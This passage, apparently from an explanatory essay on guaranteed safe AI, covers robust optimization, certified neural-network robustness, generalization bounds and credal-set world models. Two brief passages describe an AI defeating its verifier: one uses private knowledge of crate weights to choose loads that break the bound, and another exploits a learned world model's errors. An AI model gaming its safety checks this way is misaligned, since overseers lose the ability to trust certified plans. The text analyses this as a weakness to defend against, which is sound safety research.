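Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warned in 2002 that planners should use ellipsoidal sets in this way only if they have strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that large errors are suitably rare. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) argues that independence is a substantive assumption that analysts have to defend, not one to adopt merely because it is convenient. If two treatments tend to succeed or fail together, assuming independence may understate the chance that both fail. Conversely, if one quantity tends to fall when another rises, assuming independence may exaggerate the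 chance of an extreme combination.

A planner who doesn't assume that the errors are independent needs a much larger reserve. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (Goldberg, Poss and Shtern, 2025) lists bounds that require only the average errors and the covariances, which measure how far the errors vary and how strongly pairs of them move together. Suppose the planner knows that each crate's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 kg, and that the errors are uncorrelated, though they may still depend on one another in more complicated ways. Under a bound for a single constraint, the planner then needs a reserve of 281 kg to keep the chance of overload to at most 1%, compared with 86 kg for independent errors.

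Another bound in the same paper limits the chance that the errors, taken together, fall outside an ellipsoid. For the crates, it would require a reserve of 4,000 kg, ten times what the worst case requires. A planner who used this bound without checking the simple box could wrongly conclude that guaranteeing safety was impractical.

Goldberg and colleagues propose a set for quantities that vary smoothly, such as traffic delays on neighbouring roads or oxygen levels in a tumour. The set gives each quantity an interval and limits how much neighbouring quantities can differ. In their experiments, the resulting plans performed about as well as plans from ellipsoidal sets and took much less time to compute. However, the set allows all the quantities to be at the top of their intervals together, so it can't reduce the lorry's reserve, which depends on the total. It helps with constraints that depend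 on differences between neighbouring quantities, because it excludes cases where one road is jammed and the next is empty.

### Opponents and better-informed planners

As with the tampered drug, probabilities don't help against an opponent, who can add weight to every crate. The other guarantee still works if the opponent can reach only a limited number of crates. A reserve of 86 kg protects against an opponent who can tamper with any 43 crates, even one who knows the plan and chooses the crates that would do the most harm.

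For a power grid, Γ might be the number of controllers that an attacker can take over. If they all run the same software, a single vulnerability may give the attacker all of them, and a budget of 43 out of 200 has no justification. Separate passwords and different suppliers could justify such a budget, but engineers would have to show that these defences fail separately. Even without an attacker, a heatwave can make a limited budget unjustified, because it raises demand in many places at once.

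The bound also assumes that whoever makes the plan doesn't know the errors. Suppose an AI selects 200 of 400 crates, whose weight errors are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and +2 kg. If the AI has learned the true weights and benefits from carrying heavy crates, it can choose the half that are heaviest relative to their stated weights. These exceed their stated weights by about 1 kg on average, or 200 kg in total. The world model correctly describes the 400 crates, but its probability bound doesn't apply to the 200 the AI has chosen. Full protection would still work, but a verifier that relies on errors cancelling out needs some assurance that the AI doesn't know more about them than the world model contains.

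### Learning the uncertainty set from data

In the lorry example, somebody gave the planner the intervals and the budget. Fairbrother and colleagues write that a principled way to construct budgeted sets from data is still "largely unknown", more than 20 years after the sets appeared.

Their own method begins with a list of observed cost scenarios. It looks for a budgeted set that resembles the list closely enough to limit the loss from using one in place of the other. They measure the resemblance with two factors:

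- α is how much they must scale up the observed scenarios so that, for every point in the budgeted set, some scenario or mixture of scenarios has costs at least as high.
- β is how much they must scale up the budgeted set so that, for every observed scenario, some point in the set has costs at least as high.

Over the observed scenarios, the worst-case cost of a plan based on the budgeted set is then at most αβ times the lowest achievable. In the paper's illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the plan's worst-case cost is at most 56% above that minimum. Calculating α is computationally hard in general, but the paper's fast approximate methods found sets with guarantees close to the best possible.

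The guarantee covers only the observed scenarios. If one of them is a heatwave, the method accounts for many costs rising together. It offers no protection against a heatwave when the data contain none, beyond what the set happens to include.

Distributionally robust optimization requires a plan to perform well under the worst probability distribution in a set. One common set contains every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the distribution of the observed data. This distance is the smallest average amount that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other.

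Suppose the company has weighed many complete loads, and every one was at least 50 kg below the lorry's limit. Moving one load in a hundred up to the limit would shift the weights by an average of at least 0.5 kg. If the true distribution lies within a distance of 1 kg of the records, the chance of overload is at most 2%. The planner doesn't have to assume that the crates are independent, because the recorded totals already reflect any common errors.

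Choosing the distance is difficult. The planner can calculate a suitable one if past loads are a random sample from the same distribution as future loads, but this fails if the company gets new customers or an opponent changes tactics. The sample may also have to be enormous. For distributions over *d* quantities, where *d* is more than two, halving the distance while still being sure to include the true distribution can take about 2^*d* times as much data, which is impossible in practice for 200 separate weights. The planner can learn about the total weight of a load from far fewer records because it is only one quantity, but then the guarantee covers only the total.

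### Deciding after some of the uncertainty resolves

Everything so far assumes that the planner makes every decision before learning any of the uncertain numbers. Nemirovski shows that, under this assumption, even the wording of a constraint can matter. A planner can require the load to be at most the lorry's capacity, or require the load plus the unused capacity to equal the total capacity. These are equivalent when the weights are known, but when the weights are uncertain and the planner has to fix the unused capacity in advance, the second version has no solution, because no single number is right for every possible load. In Nemirovski's numerical example, a plan that tolerates sizeable errors under the first wording fails under the second with any error. A verifier could therefore reject a good plan only because of how a constraint was written.

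Adjustable robust optimization allows a planner to leave some decisions until more is known. Suppose ten towns may need up to 100 water pumps in total after a flood, but nobody knows which towns will need them. If the planner has to station the pumps beforehand and can't move them, each town needs 100, for a total of 1,000. If lorries can deliver the pumps after the flood starts, 100 are enough. The uncertainty beforehand is the same in both cases, but in the second the planner can see where the pumps are needed before sending them.

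The example extends one of Nemirovski's, in which two uncertain requirements can add up to at most 1. He points out that this limit doesn't change the result if the planner makes all decisions in advance, which he calls counter-intuitive. The limit helps only when some decisions can wait. A more accurate world model may therefore not increase the number of certified actions unless the AI can respond to what it observes.

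To prove an adjustable plan safe, the planner has to find a rule for the later decisions that works for every possible observation. Searching through every rule is usually impractical, so planners consider only simple ones, such as sending a fixed number of pumps for every centimetre of floodwater. The proof is still sound, but the planner may miss plans that need a more complicated rule. In robust sequential decision problems, the result also depends on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst case at each step can be chosen independently of the other steps.

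Early decisions can also change which uncertainties matter. If a company decides not to build a factory, the factory's uncertain output no longer matters. *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2020) considers budgets that cover several uncertain quantities, some of which the planner's choices can make irrelevant. When that happens, the budget should shrink, because keeping the original one makes the plan too conservative.

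As with a fallback controller, waiting helps only while there is still time to act. A lorry driver who learns halfway across a bridge that the lorry is too heavy can no longer unload a few crates.

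## Certified neural networks: how much accuracy a proof costs

The weight of a lorry's load is a sum, so a planner can calculate its worst case exactly. A neural network's worst case is far harder to find, because the network passes its inputs through many layers of sums with a nonlinear step after each. Researchers have spent years trying to prove that image classifiers withstand small changes to their input. They know every number in the network, so their bounds are loose because the worst case is hard to calculate, not because they lack information about the world.

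### What a robustness certificate covers

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier picks the wrong class. A robustness certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within a distance ε of one particular image.

The most common test, CIFAR-10, uses small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each photograph is 32 pixels square and has three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. With ε = 8/255, each number may change by up to 8, independently of the others. The permitted images form a box in 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier must label every image in it correctly. The box is still tiny, since it would take more than 10^3,600 such boxes to cover every possible image.

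Researchers report three figures. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after a strong attack program has searched the box for an error. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the box contains no error. The true share of images with no error in the box lies between the last two figures, because an attack can miss an error and a verifier can fail to certify a box that has none, as *LiST* (2026) explains.

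Certified accuracy measures usefulness as well as safety. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly robust and trivial to verify, but its certified accuracy is 10% on a test set where one image in ten shows a cat.

### Interval bound propagation

Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, so for large networks verifiers usually over-approximate it. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, has four steps:

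1. Give each input number an interval, such as its value plus or minus 8.
2. At each layer, find the smallest and largest value that every weighted sum could take if each term were free to take its own worst value.
3. Apply the nonlinear step to both ends of each interval. In most of these networks the step is relu(*x*), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.
4. Certify the image if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

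A network that computes relu(*x*) − relu(*x*) always outputs 0. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, each copy of relu(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and interval arithmetic subtracts one interval from the other to get a range from −1 to 1. The range is too wide because the method ignores that both copies depend on the same *x*. This dependency problem also spoiled the interval calculation for the drug dose. Splitting the input range at 0 doesn't solve it, because for *x* between 0 and 1 the method still returns −1 to 1.

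Real networks contain many pairs of terms that partly cancel like this. Each layer also starts from the previous layer's box, so the error grows with depth, much as the wrapping effect makes it grow with time.

### Linear relaxation with branch and bound

The CROWN family of verifiers uses straight lines as bounds instead of intervals. If the input to a relu lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, its graph stays on or below the line joining its two endpoints and on or above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier carries these lines through the network, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel.

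In the example, relu(*x*) is at most *x*/2 + 1/2 and at least α*x*, so the output is at most *x*/2 + 1/2 − α*x*. With α = 0 or α = 1, this bound reaches 1 somewhere in the range, which is no better than intervals. With α = 1/2, the *x* cancels and leaves 1/2, so the verifier gets a range from −1/2 to 1/2. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes automatically.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error. The verifier handles positive and negative *x* separately. If *x* is positive, both copies equal *x*, and if it is negative, both equal 0. The output is 0 in either case, so the bound is exact. But 30 neurons whose inputs could be positive or negative can produce more than a billion cases. The verifier splits only where its bound isn't yet tight enough, and stops without a proof if it runs out of time.

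α,β-CROWN, which combines these steps and adds further constraints called cutting planes, won the latest annual competition for such tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers of the previous year's contest, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had entrants fix their tools' settings before seeing the final test sets. The scores rank the tools fairly, but they say little about how far verification has come, because the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 however few of the problems it solves.

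A proof about a neural network may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and rounding can change the network's answer for an image very close to a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues now check counterexamples on fixed software and hardware. They acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't settle which of them are right.

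### Randomized smoothing

A third method treats the network as a black box, so it works at any size:

1. Make thousands of copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Classify all the copies and answer with the most common class.
3. From the counts, calculate a probability *p* such that, with high confidence, noisy copies fall in that class at least that often.
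4. If *p* is above 1/2, certify the answer for every image within the distance *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

A normally distributed quantity has probability *p* of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations. *R* is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The formula can be explained by picturing the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, which moves when the image is altered. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. Since a share *p* of the cloud starts on the correct side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the centre. When the centre reaches the boundary, half the cloud has crossed it, and the most common class may change. With σ = 0.5, *R* is 0.64 if *p* is 0.9 and 1.16 if *p* is 0.99.

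The number of copies limits the radius. Even if 10,000 copies all fall in one class, we can only say with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.9993, so *R* can't exceed about 3.2σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports tests of plain smoothing on handwritten digits. With σ = 0.25, it certified 69% of digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1. With σ = 0.5, it certified 71% at a radius of 1. But with σ = 1, the smoothed classifier got only 77% of unaltered digits right.

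*Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a newer variant that uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy, then passes the result to a ready-made classifier. This allows the use of strong classifiers, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which has 88.6% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers the whole slow procedure, not the classifier on its own.

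Smoothing is also poorly suited to the boxes in the CIFAR-10 test. To contain the whole box for 8/255, a Euclidean ball needs a radius of (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74. With 10,000 copies, that requires a σ of at least 0.54. For a photograph 224 pixels square and a box of 4/255, the radius is 6.1 and σ has to be about 1.9, nearly twice the full range from black to white.

### The accuracy gap

The fairest comparisons use the same network design and the same perturbation. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained pairs of seven-layer networks. One network in each pair learned from attacked images, a method called adversarial training, while the other was trained with a method meant to make its robustness provable. De Palma shrank the photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to 64 pixels square. The certified figures for adversarial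 training cover only the first 500 test images.

| Test and perturbation | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | For proof | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | For proof | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet (reduced), 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0% |
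| ImageNet (reduced), 1/255 | For proof | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, have since slightly raised the certified figures on CIFAR-10, to 65.1% and 35.8%. They also list SortNet, a specialised design that reaches 40.4% at 8/255.

Larger networks do much better when no proof is required. The most robust CIFAR-10 network listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for perturbations of 8/255 has 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, the most robust network has 78.8% ordinary accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under attack with a perturbation of 4/255, four times the size of De Palma's.

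The gap at 8/255 has also widened. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, a network from 2018 has 44.0% accuracy under attack and one from 2020 has 65.9%. The best in Bunzel's list has 75.3%. Meanwhile, plain interval training, one of the oldest certified methods, reaches 35.3% certified accuracy with careful tuning, half a point below the newest result for ordinary ReLU networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

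They also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use for testing. When Kaulen and his co-authors tuned on separate images at 2/255, every method gave worse results, so the published figures are probably too high. Verification is also slow. Checking one method's best networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and didn't change how the networks compared.

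### The price of robustness and the price of proof

Some of the lost accuracy comes from training for robustness and would be lost even without a verifier. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained networks averaged 7.6 percentage points lower in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255.

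Requiring a proof lowers accuracy further. In De Palma's pairs, ordinary accuracy falls by 6.6 points at 2/255 and by 23 points at 8/255, while accuracy under attack falls by much less, 2.7 and 5.2 points. The loss nearly disappears on the simple task of recognising handwritten digits. Melis and colleagues lost 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy at a perturbation of 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range, and certified 94% of the digits.

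Most of the loss at 8/255 comes from training the network to be simple enough to verify, which makes it worse at recognising pictures. Loose bounds on the finished network add very little to the loss. Attacks fail on 36.4% of images and the verifier certifies 35.1%, so a perfect verifier would add less than 1.5 points. At 2/255, where the network keeps more of its ability, a perfect verifier might add up to 6 points.

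The verifier is nearly useless for adversarially trained networks. It proves no images safe at 8/255, although attacks fail on 41.6% of them. Nobody knows how many of those images are safe, and stronger attacks might succeed on some of them. Early RobustBench entries include four published defences that kept less than 2% accuracy when tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Their designers had presumably tested them with weaker attacks.

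### Why looser bounds can train better networks

To make a network provable, designers run a verifier during training and penalise the network for bad bounds. Surprisingly, intervals, the loosest bounds, have worked better here than tighter ones. De Palma, like Melis and colleagues, gives the usual explanation, which is that interval bounds change smoothly as the weights change, while tighter bounds can jump. Training lowers the penalty by adjusting the weights in small steps, and jumps make a good step harder to find.

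Interval training also changes the network so that the interval bounds are closer to its true output range. If both terms of the small example have weight *a*, it computes *a* × relu(*x*) − *a* × relu(*x*), and the interval bound is plus or minus *a*. Training against this bound shrinks *a*, which tightens the bound and loses nothing here, because the output is 0 for any *a*. But a real network may use large weights that partly cancel to tell a cat from a dog, and shrinking them would reduce its accuracy.

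Most of the best recent methods therefore mix the two kinds of training. They minimise κ times the interval penalty plus (1 − κ) times the penalty on attacked images. As Melis and colleagues lowered κ from 0.05 to 0.0005, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

The mixed penalty is no longer a sound bound, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

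### What the impossibility theorems prove

Mathematicians have asked whether the gap is unavoidable. Suppose a network has to output the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. It can compute *y* + relu(*x* − *y*), which is never above 1, but bounding it with intervals gives an upper bound of 2, and bounding it with lines gives 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024) that no relu network can compute the larger of two numbers and also have exact bounds for every box of inputs, even when the bounds use the tightest convex description of each single neuron.

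*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove.

These theorems are about exact bounds from a single pass through the network. Branch and bound avoids the limit by splitting the problem into cases, which takes more computation. An earlier theorem by the same three researchers shows that for any continuous function, some relu network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as one likes. That network may be enormous, and training may never find it. So the theorems rule out a verifier that always gets exact bounds in a single pass, but they don't set a ceiling on certified accuracy. The stall at 8/255 could reflect a limit of relu networks, as De Palma suspects, or of the ways people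 train them.

Some networks are designed to limit how fast their scores can change as the input changes, so a large enough lead for one class proves that small changes to the input won't alter the answer. This design builds in the Lipschitz bound used in reachability analysis. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to more than a billion parameters and certifies 8% more than earlier work on ImageNet at a Euclidean distance of 1. Spread evenly over a photograph 224 pixels square, that distance changes each color value by less than one brightness level.

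Such certificates do not cover changes outside the ball. The Lipschitz network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for a Euclidean distance of 36/255. When an attacker may instead change every pixel value by up to 8/255, its accuracy falls to 21%.

### Generalization bounds that stopped being vacuous

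Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can point to generalization bounds as a more encouraging precedent. These bounds give an upper limit on how often a trained network will be wrong on new inputs, and for large networks they were long vacuous.

The simplest version shows why. For one fixed network and *n* random images, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than *t* is at most exp(−2*nt*²). Training picks the network after seeing the images, so the bound has to hold for every network it might have picked. If *b* bits are enough to describe any of them, there are at most 2^*b*, and adding up their chances of failure gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

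true error ≤ training error + √((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

A network with a million 32-bit parameters needs 32 million bits. With 50,000 training images, the last term is about 15, or 1,500%. Compressing the network to 5,000 bits would reduce the term to 19%, low enough for the bound to rule out some error rates.

Dziugaite and Roy used a related method in 2017. They looked for a distribution of parameter settings that all worked well, which takes less information to describe than a single exact setting. They tested a three-layer network on handwritten digits, and their bound holds when the network draws its parameters at random from that distribution. The later bounds for modified language models relied on compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* reports that one of them covers a version of LLaMA2 with only 2 bits per parameter.

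Bounds have since improved for unmodified networks, meaning networks exactly as their users would run them. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) proves an error of at most 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, a harder test with 100 classes. The paper describes its CIFAR-100 bound as the first on that test to rule out any error rate. The same method still rules out nothing on CIFAR-100 for another design, the vision transformer. For a plain network that misclassifies 44% of CIFAR images, it gives a bound above 95%.

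A bound can also be called "non-vacuous" and still guarantee very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at 14.8 bits per word or word fragment. The model's measured loss is 7.4 bits, and random guessing would score 15.6. The bound therefore guarantees that the model typically gives the right fragment a probability of about one in 29,000, compared with one in 165 as measured and one in 50,000 for guessing. With less data for the calculation, the bound rises to 20.1 bits, which is worse than guessing.

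Even a tight bound guarantees only that errors will be rare on average, for inputs from the same source as the training data. It doesn't identify which inputs the network gets wrong, and it no longer applies if the source changes or an opponent picks the inputs. An ordinary test gives the same kind of guarantee more easily. If a network gets 5% of 10,000 fresh images wrong, its true error rate is at most 6.2% with 95% confidence. The progress in these bounds is encouraging, but they cover average error, and certified robustness, like most safety specifications, is about the worst case.

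*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) takes a different route to tighter bounds. It proves minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running every possible input would prove such a figure, but this takes too long for larger models. The researchers instead worked out how the networks do the task and used that to shorten the proofs. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that each network contains many small errors with no pattern, and keeping the proof short means assuming that they all add up in the worst way.

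### Checking outputs instead of networks

Critics of guaranteed safe AI can cite certified robustness as a discouraging case. The researchers know the network exactly, can state the property in one line and use photographs 32 pixels wide. Yet after years of work, they can certify only about 40% of images against changes of up to 3% of the brightness range. A world model for an advanced AI would be larger than these networks, and it would also be uncertain.

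The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a gatekeeper like the one Omohundro proposes checks what an AI produces and doesn't have to verify the AI itself. If a network with a trillion parameters writes a sorting program and a proof, the difficulty of checking the proof depends on the program, and nobody has to bound what else the network might have written.

The same difficulty arises wherever the check depends on a neural network. A gatekeeper for a robot may need one to recognise people in a camera image. It could certify the network's answer for each image as it arrives, since a verifier can prove that an answer is stable without needing the correct answer. But a stable answer may still be wrong, and if certification fails for most images, the fallback controller will run the robot most of the time.

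A learned world model, such as the network that learns the rules of chess, is even harder to certify. A low average error rate is not enough if the AI can exploit the network's errors. The guarantee then needs an error bound that holds for every position the AI could reach, and certificates for small boxes around known examples cover almost none of those positions.

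## Sets of probabilities as world models

The makers of a world model, unlike researchers who certify image classifiers, have to represent what they don't know. In guaranteed safe AI, they do this with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions.

Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that a single probability distribution isn't always available. Some ranges of possibilities come with no probabilities, and often there isn't even a natural way to treat them all as equally likely.

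### Upper and lower probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member has one precise opinion that fits the evidence. Its main example is an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every committee member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3.

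The lowest probability that any member gives an event is its lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. A verifier can then certify an action if the upper probability of harm is at most δ, the risk that society accepts. If drawing a blue marble did harm, the verifier could certify a draw only if δ were at least 2/3, even if the urn held no blue marbles. If someone checked 59 of the 60 unknown marbles and found them all yellow, the upper probability would fall to 1/90, or 1.1%.

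Adding distributions to a credal set can't make a sound guarantee false, but it can raise the upper probability of harm and never lowers it. If the set contains all distributions, then for any action that could conceivably do harm, one of them gives harm a probability of 1, so the verifier certifies no such action.

### Belief inertia

The standard rule for learning from evidence updates each distribution in the credal set by Bayes' theorem, and the results form the new set. One might expect this to shrink the set of all distributions to something useful.

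Suppose an action is either dangerous or safe, and a test gives a result that is 1,000 times as likely if the action is safe. The table shows how four members of the committee respond when the test gives this result once, and again when an independent repeat gives the same result.

| Probability of danger at first | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
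| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most members come to think the action is safe, but a full committee has a member for every possible starting opinion, including some who started out more certain of danger. Whatever the test result, some member ends up at each possible final opinion. The committee's probabilities of danger therefore still range from 0 to 1, however many tests are run.

Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem back at least to Isaac Levi's work in 1980. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book set out a general theory of imprecise probability, was not troubled by it because he thought a trivial model suited complete ignorance. He also pointed out that a set slightly smaller than the full one can lead to reasonable conclusions. If the makers in the example exclude starting probabilities of danger above 99%, the upper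 probability falls to 9% after one test and to 0.01% after two.

Rinard goes further in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, arguing that a lack of evidence should not lead anyone to a belief that spans the whole range from 0 to 1, partly because such a belief can make learning from experience impossible. For a verifier, however, capping the probability of harm at 0.99 assumes that the action has at least a 1% chance of being safe, which is a weak assumption but one the test can't establish.

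Another approach is to change the updating rule. Alpha Cut discards members that gave the evidence a much lower probability than the best member did. With a cutoff of one tenth, it would remove every member in the example that started above about 0.9, and the upper probability would fall to 0.9% after one test. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (2025) compares this rule with two others and finds problems with it and more promising alternatives. A safety proof would also have to account for the chance that an unlikely test result makes the rule discard the correct member.

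### What harmless trials can prove

Walley's imprecise beta model is a well-known way to start with almost no opinion and still learn. It applies to repeated trials that all have the same unknown chance of harm. Each member of the committee begins as if it had already seen *s* imaginary trials, but members disagree about what share of them did harm. After *n* real trials with *k* harms, the probability of harm on the next trial lies between

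*k*/(*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

Before any trials, this range runs from 0 to 1. It narrows as trials accumulate, because each member's starting probability counts for at most *s* trials. With *s* = 2, a common choice, 1,000 harmless trials bring the upper probability down to 0.002. To reach one in a million, the makers need about two million trials if all are harmless, or three million if one does harm.

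Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. The imprecise beta model with *s* = 2 gives an upper value twice as high. This caution is reasonable, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without failing. They also warn that people may start to drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them, in which case the earlier test record no longer applies.

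For advanced AI, counting trials is rarely practical. Nobody can run two million trials of an action that might start a pandemic, and an AI that writes a different program every time may never repeat an action. The makers therefore need a reason to think that results from one situation apply to another. In the drug example, the doctor could use the measured effect of a dose of 3 to certify a dose of 10 only because the effect was proportional to the dose in the model.

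Knowing how a system can fail also reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose harm occurs only if three separate safeguards all fail. With *s* = 2, 198 successful tests of a safeguard give it an upper failure probability of 1%. If the safeguards fail independently, the upper probability that all three fail is one in a million. This takes 594 tests, while testing the system as a whole would take about two million to reach the same bound. Safety engineers use fault trees for calculations like this, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to get stronger bounds from tests.

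But if the makers can't justify independence, the credal set has to include distributions in which one cause disables all three safeguards. The upper probability of harm is then 1%, 10,000 times higher than under independence. As with the crates and the faulty scale, testing each safeguard separately can't rule out a common cause.

### Rectangularity and risks that move

For a system that acts repeatedly, the verifier can use a robust Markov decision process, which Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui analysed in 2005. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The robust version allows a set of possible probabilities instead, and the planner looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

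Finding the best policy is practical if the set is rectangular, meaning that each step has its own independent worst case. A computer can then start at the last step and work backwards, solving one small problem at a time. Without rectangularity, finding the best policy is computationally hard in general.

Suppose a hidden factor creates a 10% risk of harm either on every odd step or on every even step, and nobody knows which. If the factor is fixed, a run of ten steps contains five risky ones, so the chance of harm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But any single step might be a risky one, so a rectangular model allows a 10% risk at every step, and the verifier's upper bound is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

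The bound of 65% is sound because the rectangular set contains both of the real possibilities. But the set also contains impossible combinations, just as the box that a verifier puts around a turned square in reachability analysis contains points outside the square. The error grows with the number of places the risk might be. Suppose the makers know that exactly one of a run's 100 steps carries a 10% risk, but not which one. The true risk for the whole run is 10%, but the rectangular bound is over 99.99%, so the guarantee is almost vacuous.

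To fix this, the makers can add the hidden factor to the model's state. The verifier then calculates the risk once for each value of the factor and takes the highest result, which is 41% in the odd-or-even example. This takes more computation, since 20 hidden yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations. If an opponent can change the risk from step to step, this fix is a mistake and 65% is the correct answer.

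A verifier can lose similar information when it checks actions one at a time. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. The worst-case expected result of either bet is a loss of 10, so a verifier that forbids expected losses would reject each one. Together the bets always win 5, but the verifier can certify them only if it checks them as a single plan.

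### Hypotheses about part of the world

All these guarantees require the credal set to contain the true distribution. Similarly, the strongest guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the true world. An AI's surroundings include the AI itself, along with people and other AI systems at least as complex, so no hypothesis it could compute would describe everything. A Bayesian agent in this position can become confidently wrong, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

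Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, deals with this by using partial hypotheses, which constrain some features of the world and allow anything for the rest. In the simplest version, a partial hypothesis is a credal set, and the agent judges a policy by its worst-case expected value over the distributions in the set. The agent can still give ordinary probabilities to different partial hypotheses when it has grounds for them.

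A partial hypothesis can constrain very little. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a family of hypotheses that each recommend one action in each state. Each hypothesis guarantees a minimum average for the immediate reward plus a measure of how good the next state is if the agent takes the recommended action, and allows any outcome if it takes another. An agent that knew only this would have something close to a certified action set with one action in it.

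### Updating without losing the guarantee

Updating a credal set can also make it less informative. Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.001, and running it with a fault causes harm. It has a warning light, but nobody knows whether the electrician wired it to come on when there is a fault or when there isn't. Before anyone looks at the light, the risk of running the machine is exactly 0.1%.

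Then someone sees that the light is on. If the wiring is normal, the machine has a fault, and if the wiring is reversed, it doesn't. With nothing known about the wiring, the probability of a fault now ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens if the light is off, so a verifier that updates in the standard way would withdraw its certificate whatever the light shows. This effect is called dilation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a painted coin. Free information never makes a decision worse on average under a single distribution, but because of dilation it can under a set of distributions.

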